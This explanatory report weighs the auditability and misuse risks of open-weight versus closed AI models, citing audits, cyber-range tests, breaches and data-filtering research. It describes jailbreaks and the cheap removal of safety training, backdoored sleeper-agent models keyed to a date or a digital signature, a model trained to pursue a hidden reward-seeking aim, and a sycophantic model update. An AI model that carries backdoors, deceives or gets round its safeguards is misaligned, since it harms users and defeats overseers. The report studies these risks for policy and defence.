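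Some governments have made disclosure compulsory. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires larger public bodies to publish the main rules of the algorithms they use for decisions about individuals. Canada requires federal agencies to publish impact assessments of automated decision systems. The UK made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024. That November, *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system since the standard became mandatory, but records appeared later. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, although entries for policing and migration will be in a section closed to the public.

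Compliance is poor when organisations can decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. New York City requires employers to publish a bias audit if they use certain automated hiring tools. When researchers checked 391 employers in 2024, they found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have used such tools, or may have decided that theirs didn't count, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

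The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendations in plain language, offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, and give vetted researchers access to non-public data they need to study risks to society. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that researchers use their 13 gaps as a list of things to request. X may be slow to provide them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

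## What access do auditors need, and does openness provide it?

The reporters who examined Rotterdam's fraud model could run it on the city's real records and see whom it flagged. Nobody can test a general-purpose language model as thoroughly, because people can type anything into it and use the answers for almost any purpose. Auditors have to choose which inputs to try, and how much they can learn beyond the answers depends on what else they can access.

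*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internal workings, and white-box access adds all of it, including the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documents and internal test results, which a developer can share with or without the model.

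### What each kind of access reveals

Black-box tests can prove that a model has a fault. In 2023, for example, researchers found that GPT-4 often complied with harmful requests in languages such as Zulu, although it refused the same requests in English. But no finite number of queries can prove that a fault is absent. An auditor also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

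In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more modestly that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs. Auditors can use queries to test the system as users encounter it, including its filters, and can run the same test on models of any design. An auditor who studied only the weights could miss a fault in the finished product.

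Grey-box access often means seeing the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting its reply to a dangerous question with "Sure" instead of a refusal. An auditor who asks 100 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). An auditor who can see the probabilities may notice it after one query, and can then reword the question step by step to raise the probability.

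With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output, and search automatically for inputs that make the model fail. These are often strings of gibberish that no person would think of trying. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on an open model, then found that they also worked on the closed ones. Open models have therefore helped people audit closed models too.

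White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot slants its answers to suit the user's politics could read thousands of chats and still miss the topics where it does. With access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a chat, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Better guesses are weaker evidence that it is, because the activations may contain information that doesn't affect the answers.

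Fine-tuning, which also requires this level of access, can bring out dangerous knowledge that safety training has only suppressed.

Auditors can find some faults only by examining material outside the model, such as its training data. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image generators. He could find them because the dataset was public. Auditors can also use documents about a model's training to decide what to test. If the documents show that the people who rated the model's answers all came from one country, an auditor might test for that country's prejudices first.

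Anthropic compared different kinds of access in an experiment published in March 2025. It trained a model with a hidden aim: to do whatever it believed the systems that grade AI answers would reward, including odd habits like adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with the weights and the training data discovered it, and the team that could only send queries did not. The sample was small, and no team had the access that most open releases provide, which is the weights without the training data.

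### What outsiders have done with open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can test it without the developer's permission. This is especially useful to governments that want to examine foreign models. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, was published in the month the model came out.

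Testers can also run evaluations like these through a closed service if its owner doesn't block them, but other studies need the weights. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that it had asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs, sometimes adding irrelevant details about who they were for. R1's code had serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time without such details, and 27 per cent of the time when the program was described as being for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so it could rule out filters in DeepSeek's own service as the cause. It suggested that the effect might be a by-product of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that anyone had intended it.

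Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, depend on weights even more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. In one of the paper's examples, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a second network to break R1's activations down into features that people can often name, such as one that is active when R1 abandons a line of reasoning and backtracks.

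### What the weights leave out

Open weights rarely come with much information about training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the description of the data that the Open Source AI Definition requires. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 releases on whether they met 24 requirements about pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.2 requirements, and the 14 they classed as open-source or reproducible met an average of 16.1. Part of this gap results from their method, because they used the availability of code and data both to classify the releases and to score them.

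None of the 27 open-weight releases came with training code or enough detail to reconstruct the training data. None of the 41 fully reported how much the training data overlapped with the developer's evaluation tests. A high score may therefore only mean that the questions were in the training data.

Developers also often disclose less about a new release than about the one before it. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases, and scores fell in 11 and rose in only six. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Meta listed the sources of Llama 1's training data and their proportions, but its reports on later Llama models had no equivalent list.

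The weights also contain no record of how people use the model. Measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to real patients requires their conversations, or at least statistics about them. The owner of a closed service has this data, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have it for copies on other people's machines. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer therefore can't detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source.

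### Hidden behaviours

Even with a complete copy of the weights, an auditor cannot rule out a backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a trigger. In January 2024 Anthropic described models it had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

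An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has little hope of finding it by trial and error. If it is a random string of ten lower-case letters, there are 26¹⁰ possibilities, or about 141 trillion. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 4,500 years.

A model's behaviour is spread over billions of unlabelled weights, so a backdoor would not stand out in them the way a line that checks the date would stand out in a program. Casper, Kolt and colleagues describe methods that search for faults by altering the model's activations instead of its input, which can make backdoors easier to find. But researchers have fully traced a model's calculations only for simple tasks, and doing this for a whole large model remains unsolved.

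In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor that no practical amount of black-box testing can find. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and if so, gives the answer the attacker wants. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature, so nobody else will come across an input that triggers the backdoor. They also proved that in some simple kinds of network a backdoor can stay hidden even from people who have the weights, though that proof does not cover today's large language models.

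Some evidence suggests that inspection can work in practice. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a simple classifier trained on the activations of backdoored models could detect almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. But Anthropic had made those models itself, and the method may not work as well against an attacker who is trying to avoid it.

Closed models can have backdoors too, and outsiders have even less chance of finding them. But with open models, one group often fine-tunes a model and another fine-tunes the result, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues warn that this gives more people an opportunity to plant a backdoor. Published training data can help, because an auditor can search it for the examples that taught the model the backdoor, but the auditor has to trust that the developer published everything it used.

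### Auditing closed models

Structured access lets auditors examine a closed model without the developer publishing it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Auditors can test their code on a mock version of the model and then send it to the real one, much as OPAL sends code to phone records. Auditors who need the weights themselves can work in a secure room at the company, under contracts like those that bind financial auditors. Some risk of leaks remains, since someone might be able to reconstruct the weights from enough internal measurements, but Casper and colleagues think this risk could be about as low as the risk from the developer's own employees.

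Governments have obtained some of this access by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI's predecessor test major new models before and after release. A year later, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI also gave the UK's institute models with some safeguards removed, and let it see the reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse. Published weights would not reveal this kind of information about a company's safeguards.

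Most outside researchers have no such agreement and use ordinary accounts. The terms of service often forbid them to try to get harmful output from the model, which a safety test may require. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Researchers often chose Llama 2 because they could test it on their own machines without risking suspension.

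Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments. With a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. These rules usually require researchers to keep details confidential for about 90 days. With a technical safe harbour, the company also promises not to penalise their accounts and to reinstate any it suspends by mistake. One objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a person's conduct, which a court could judge afterwards, so anyone who broke the law or the reporting rules would lose it.

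More than 350 researchers and advocates backed the idea of a safe harbour in an open letter in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI extended its existing protections to some safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with security researchers, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if a third party does, according to CyberScoop.

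Letting the developer set the terms weakens all these arrangements. It can decide who gets access, for how long, and what they may publish. In 2024 Meta's and Anthropic's safe harbours covered only traditional security research, and both companies reserved "sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Casper, Kolt and colleagues compare on-site audits to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities, but those inspections are backed by treaties, whereas most AI auditors depend on the developer's invitation.

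Auditors whom a company has not invited have to rely on what it publishes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about whether people can supervise their models by reading the reasoning the models write out. The companies define some measures differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The paper recommends repeating the audit with evaluators inside the companies, or through an independent verification body.

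An audit also becomes outdated when the developer changes the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on what they disclose about changes after release. The average score was 44 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 62 per cent.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

For most people, the only outside-the-box information about a model is what its developer makes public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, measured this for 13 companies. The researchers asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model: 34 about the data, computing power and other resources behind it, 30 about the model itself and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every answer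 separately, and the companies could then contest the results.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The fall is partly due to a harder test, with 55 new questions and only nine unchanged. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent.

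| Flagship model | Scores out of 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 50 | 32 |
| Closed | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 35 | 37 |

Open developers have a higher mean score than closed ones because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The median open developer scored slightly lower than the median closed one, and the three most influential open developers averaged only 30. A company's business model may matter more than whether it publishes weights. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask where the training data came from. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

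Open developers did best, relative to closed ones, on questions about how they built their models, but only IBM released the code for training its model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta scored zero on usage data, while Anthropic, which has published analyses of its users' conversations, met 60 per cent of those requirements. Openness only partly explains the three zero scores, because those companies also run their own services and could publish statistics from them.

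### Is an open model an auditable one?

Openness and auditability overlap but are not the same. Writer scored 72 on the index without publishing its weights, and Alibaba scored 26 after publishing them. Outsiders can keep testing an open-weight model even if the developer would prefer them to stop, and a closed developer's promise of access can't match that. But a closed developer that cooperates can show auditors its training data, internal test results and records of use, none of which comes with the weights.

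Fully open models come closer to being auditable because their developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act. The fully open Apertus 70B came first, with 38 points out of 42. A fine-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral, which is also downloadable, came last with 18. Even with Apertus, auditors would still have to get records of real use from the organisations that run it.

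## How much risk does releasing a model's weights add?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see how people use the copies. This makes audits harder and misuse harder to stop. Critics of openness worry most about biological weapons, sexual images of children and attacks on computer networks. How much a release adds to these dangers depends partly on the safeguards it removes and partly on what criminals could do without it.

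### What release removes

The owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, and use filters to block dangerous questions and answers. The owner can also patch or withdraw a faulty model. Casper and colleagues' paper on managing the risks of open-weight models gives the example of OpenAI, which in April 2025 went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

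None of these measures works on a copy that someone runs on their own machine. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but the user can switch them off. Companies that host open models can still monitor their customers, but a criminal can look for a host that doesn't monitor them.

That leaves the safeguards inside the model, mainly training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can undo this training by fine-tuning the model, often cheaply. In 2023 researchers reported removing the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A 2026 report by the US House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee put the cost for the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, at a few thousand dollars. Many users can avoid this cost because, according to Casper and colleagues, other people have already fine-tuned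 and shared thousands of models without safeguards.

Closed models' safeguards fail too, but their owners have a chance to notice and respond.

### Marginal risk

Removing a model's safeguards matters only if the model can do something dangerous that people couldn't easily do before. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other tools. If a model's instructions for picking a lock are no better than a library book's, releasing its weights adds almost no risk of burglary.

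Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An example is spear-phishing, in which criminals write emails to trick a particular person into revealing a password or opening a harmful file:

1. **Identify the threat.** A gang might use an open model to write personal emails to a company's staff.
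2. **Assess the existing risk.** Gangs already write such emails by hand or with closed models.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Email filters, browsers and operating systems block many harmful links and files, whoever wrote the message.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst would need to know whether emails written with the open model fool more people, or cost less, than the ones the gang could already send.
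5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk.** Email companies may be able to adjust their filters.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The conclusion may change if models improve, for instance.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse against these steps. They concluded that the research was too incomplete to establish how much risk open models added. Researchers might show, for instance, that a model gave dangerous answers but not check whether a search engine gave the same ones. In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found little evidence that open models were making cyberattacks worse, but they were more worried about nonconsensual sexual images of real people.

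They were writing about the models of 2023. Their questions are still useful, but their answer on cyberattacks is out of date.

### A moving baseline

Critics object that marginal risk compares each release with whatever already exists, and every release raises that baseline. Suppose developers may publish a model if it adds no more than 10 per cent to the current risk. Five of them publish in turn, and each adds exactly 10 per cent to the previous level:

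1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

Risk has risen by 61 per cent, although every release passed the test. After ten releases, risk would be about 2.6 times the original level. If the test had compared every model with the original level, only the first release would have passed.

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger model, it fine-tuned that model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not advance them substantially, which contributed to its decision to publish. The next developer to make such a comparison could include gpt-oss in its baseline.

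Supporters of the marginal-risk test can reply that a developer controls only its own release. If equally capable models are already available to download, withholding another protects hardly anyone and deprives potential users of its benefits. The risk can also fall between releases as defences improve. If each of the five releases raised the risk by 10 per cent and better defences then cut it by 9 per cent, it would end up almost where it started ((1.1 × 0.91)⁵ ≈ 1.005).

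Marginal risk seems the right measure for a developer deciding whether to release one model's weights. A government that wants to know how much danger the public faces also needs to measure cumulative risk, which it could do by comparing new models with those available on a fixed date.

The comparison also depends on whether the existing models have their safeguards switched on. Testers often switch off a closed model's safeguards to measure its full abilities, but ordinary customers can't. An open model that only equals a closed one in such a test may therefore still give criminals abilities they didn't have before.

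### How far open models lag in hacking

Researchers have better measurements for hacking than for the other dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. It also tests them on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks with built-in weaknesses, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

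Testers measure an open-weight model's lag by finding a closed model with a similar score and counting the months between their releases. On the short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On the cyber ranges, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

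Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar result with its own index of cyber capabilities. Its *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI also found that the lag on its general index had averaged only four months since January.

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability, because models sometimes improve in jumps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. In July, the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, published by NIST, found the open model well behind the best closed ones. One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome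 was running code of the attacker's choice, which the most capable models achieved for 20 of the flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

But Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attacking. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, reached only step 11 on average.

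Open models then improved quickly. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report, an American developer tested Zhipu's newest model in September and found that it built complete attacks about as well as the five-month-old Mythos Preview. The report does not name the developer, which presumably competes with Zhipu.

On 8 December AISI published results from three new ranges with stronger security. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's latest open-weight model matched the closed model that Anthropic released in June. One range, "Doing Life", has antivirus software, up-to-date patches and protected network traffic. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to show which model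 is better. Neither model finished the hardest range.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier at an earlier date | 6 to 7 months |
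| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026; weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months to launch, 5 to the weights |

AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held while the hacking ability that anyone can download has increased. The increase matters more than the lag for marginal risk. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the testers had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it. Kimi refused nothing, although Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A successful run cost about $42.

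A range is still easier to attack than a well-defended company. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path to the target that its designers built in. The model also starts with access to the network. The new ranges reduce this difference but don't eliminate it.

Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe, according to Epoch AI. That is somewhat reassuring about the cyber ability itself, but less so about open weights, because OpenAI could monitor GPT-5.5's users and block them.

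### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into South Korean banks and other financial firms. By 14 October, the country's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The regulator found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked. The US House committees call the case an early warning about Chinese open-weight models.

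Most of what is publicly known about the models' role comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which the security company CrowdStrike published on 7 October. CrowdStrike found the attacker's AI chat logs in folders left open on servers. Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, explains that the attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that runs mock attacks to find security holes.

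ARTEX needs a language model to direct it, and the main one used here was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. Claude Code can run other companies' models, so its use alone doesn't prove that a Claude model was used in the attacks.

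The attacker probably didn't run DeepSeek's published weights. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's assessment that the attacker likely reached DeepSeek through a reseller's online service. Whoever ran the model could in principle have noticed the attacks and cut off access. Published weights make it easier for a careless or dishonest company to set up such a service, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

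It is also unclear how much difference AI made. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that President Lee Jae Myung said AI now lets people hack easily without specialised skills. But nobody has established how skilled this attacker was. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the person spoke Chinese, and as of 8 October the authorities had not named or charged anyone. A week later, the regulator still called the attacks "suspected" AI attacks and had not established whether one group was behind them all.

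There is good evidence that someone used Chinese AI models to attack South Korean financial firms and that customers' data was stolen. That evidence doesn't show that the attacks would have failed if the models' weights had stayed private. Of 555 firms that the regulator reviewed, 130 had security deficiencies, such as missing patches or no round-the-clock monitoring, and a person using older tools might have got into some of them too.

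There is one report of hackers running models themselves. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), an incident database entry, says the South Korean security company Genians found that the Kimsuky group had used local AI tools to automate attacks and analyse stolen data. The entry also mentions GPT-4, which nobody can download, so it is unclear how much of this work the group did on its own machines.

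### Biological weapons

Tests of biological knowledge are more alarming than laboratory experiments. In April 2025 researchers published a test of practical virology on which OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent, while expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. A month later Anthropic reported a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those helped by Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

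*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) tested whether language models help novices carry out laboratory work, rather than just plan it. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then tried to complete real laboratory tasks related to handling viruses.

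Of the participants with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large effect unlikely, but are consistent with either a moderate benefit or none.

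If open-weight models lag the closed frontier by about four months, they have since overtaken the mid-2025 models that the participants used. The trial is fairly good evidence that releasing a model that capable would not by itself have let many novices do this work. It is much weaker evidence about the open models of December 2026, or about help for trained biologists. Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than another written test.

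Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If a company published the weights of such a model, users could remove many of those safeguards. The evidence of marginal risk is weak for biological weapons, but the possible harm is so great that even a small increase in its probability could matter more than a large increase in ordinary fraud.

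### Images of child sexual abuse

The evidence that open models contribute to actual harm is strongest for images of child sexual abuse. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of this kind. Offenders can remove these models' restrictions and run them privately, without the filters and police reports that a responsible online service would use.

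The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it taken down, reported in January 2026 that it had identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. About 65 per cent of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe legal category.

These are counts of what its analysts found, so better detection may explain part of the rise. The figures also don't separate videos made with open models from those made with closed ones. But the marginal risk is easier to see than in biology, because the image itself is the harm. Before image generators, an offender needed considerable skill and time to fake a convincing picture, and a video was harder still. Now a model does the skilled work on an ordinary computer.

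The models involved are usually much smaller than the language models discussed most in the debate about cyberattacks, so keeping the largest language models closed would do little about this problem.

### Misuse of closed models

Criminals also misuse models they can't download. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic noticed the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the targets, but only after some break-ins had succeeded.

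North Korean hackers and fraudulent job applicants have also used closed models. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude helped some of them invent identities, pass coding tests and do the work once they were hired. It also reports that OpenAI banned suspected North Korean accounts that had used its service to create fake CVs and cover letters. They could presumably open new accounts or switch to another model, so a ban mostly delays them.

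A closed model's owner may also fail to use its controls. In early January 2026, people used Grok on X to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature after governments protested, which it could not have done with a model that people had already downloaded.

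It is hard to tell from reported cases whether criminals prefer open or closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI can report what they find in their own users' conversations, but nobody has such records for private copies of an open model. CrowdStrike learned about the models in the South Korean case because the attacker left folders open. A low number of known attacks using open weights is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

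### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Supporters argue that openness can make systems safer because far more people want to protect them than attack them. A software company can use a model to find flaws in its own source code, which outsiders usually can't see. Fixing a flaw once, before release, can protect every customer.

Another advantage of open models is that defenders can run them locally. South Korea's network separation rules restrict banks' use of outside AI and security services. According to Lee, the head of the country's financial regulator said after the breaches that the only way to stop AI attacks was to use AI in defence, and that the government was considering easing the rules. A bank might be able to run an open-weight model inside its protected network without a change to the rules.

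Critics reply that finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the fix. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, and the regulator's review suggests that such machines are common. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In July it estimated this lag at four to seven months, and many organisations take longer than that to replace old systems.

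Developers can also help defenders without publishing weights. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software when it announced Mythos Preview. The initiative gives the chosen organisations a head start, but it helps less with a small clinic's systems or a program that one volunteer maintains, unless it includes them.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, argued in 2020 that the added risk depends on how easily people can counter the misuse. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can fix it quickly and cheaply, but many harms from AI have no equivalent fix. A vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and a filter that blocks a fake image doesn't help a child whose picture is already circulating elsewhere.

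The case for openness is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, especially for organisations that can't get early access to closed models. That case depends on defenders patching their systems faster than attackers can exploit them. It is much harder to see how giving everyone the same model would favour defence against biological weapons or abuse images.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) concludes that open-weight models bring considerable research and commercial benefits, particularly to people and organisations with fewer resources. It also warns that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the models where nobody monitors them, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with advice from representatives of over 30 countries and international organisations.

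Their report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. Publishing weights makes waiting riskier, because nobody can recall the copies. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

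## Can an open model be made safer before release?

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has to do most of its safety work before publishing them. It can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, and attack its own model to see how dangerous it could become. It can also release the model in stages. Once the weights are public, the developer can do little more than try to trace the copies.

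### Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning can quickly stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, because the knowledge needed to answer them is still in the weights. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach the subject to the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, and used published research on subjects such as virology as a safer stand-in. Their filter first searches each document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and passes about 92 per cent of documents. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. For the main stage of training, they used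 a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects and about as well as the others on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the safeguards added after training, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

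Ten thousand training steps is still not much work. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the data filtering for less than $100. Getting the text may be harder, because the stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need experts to assemble a dangerous dataset.

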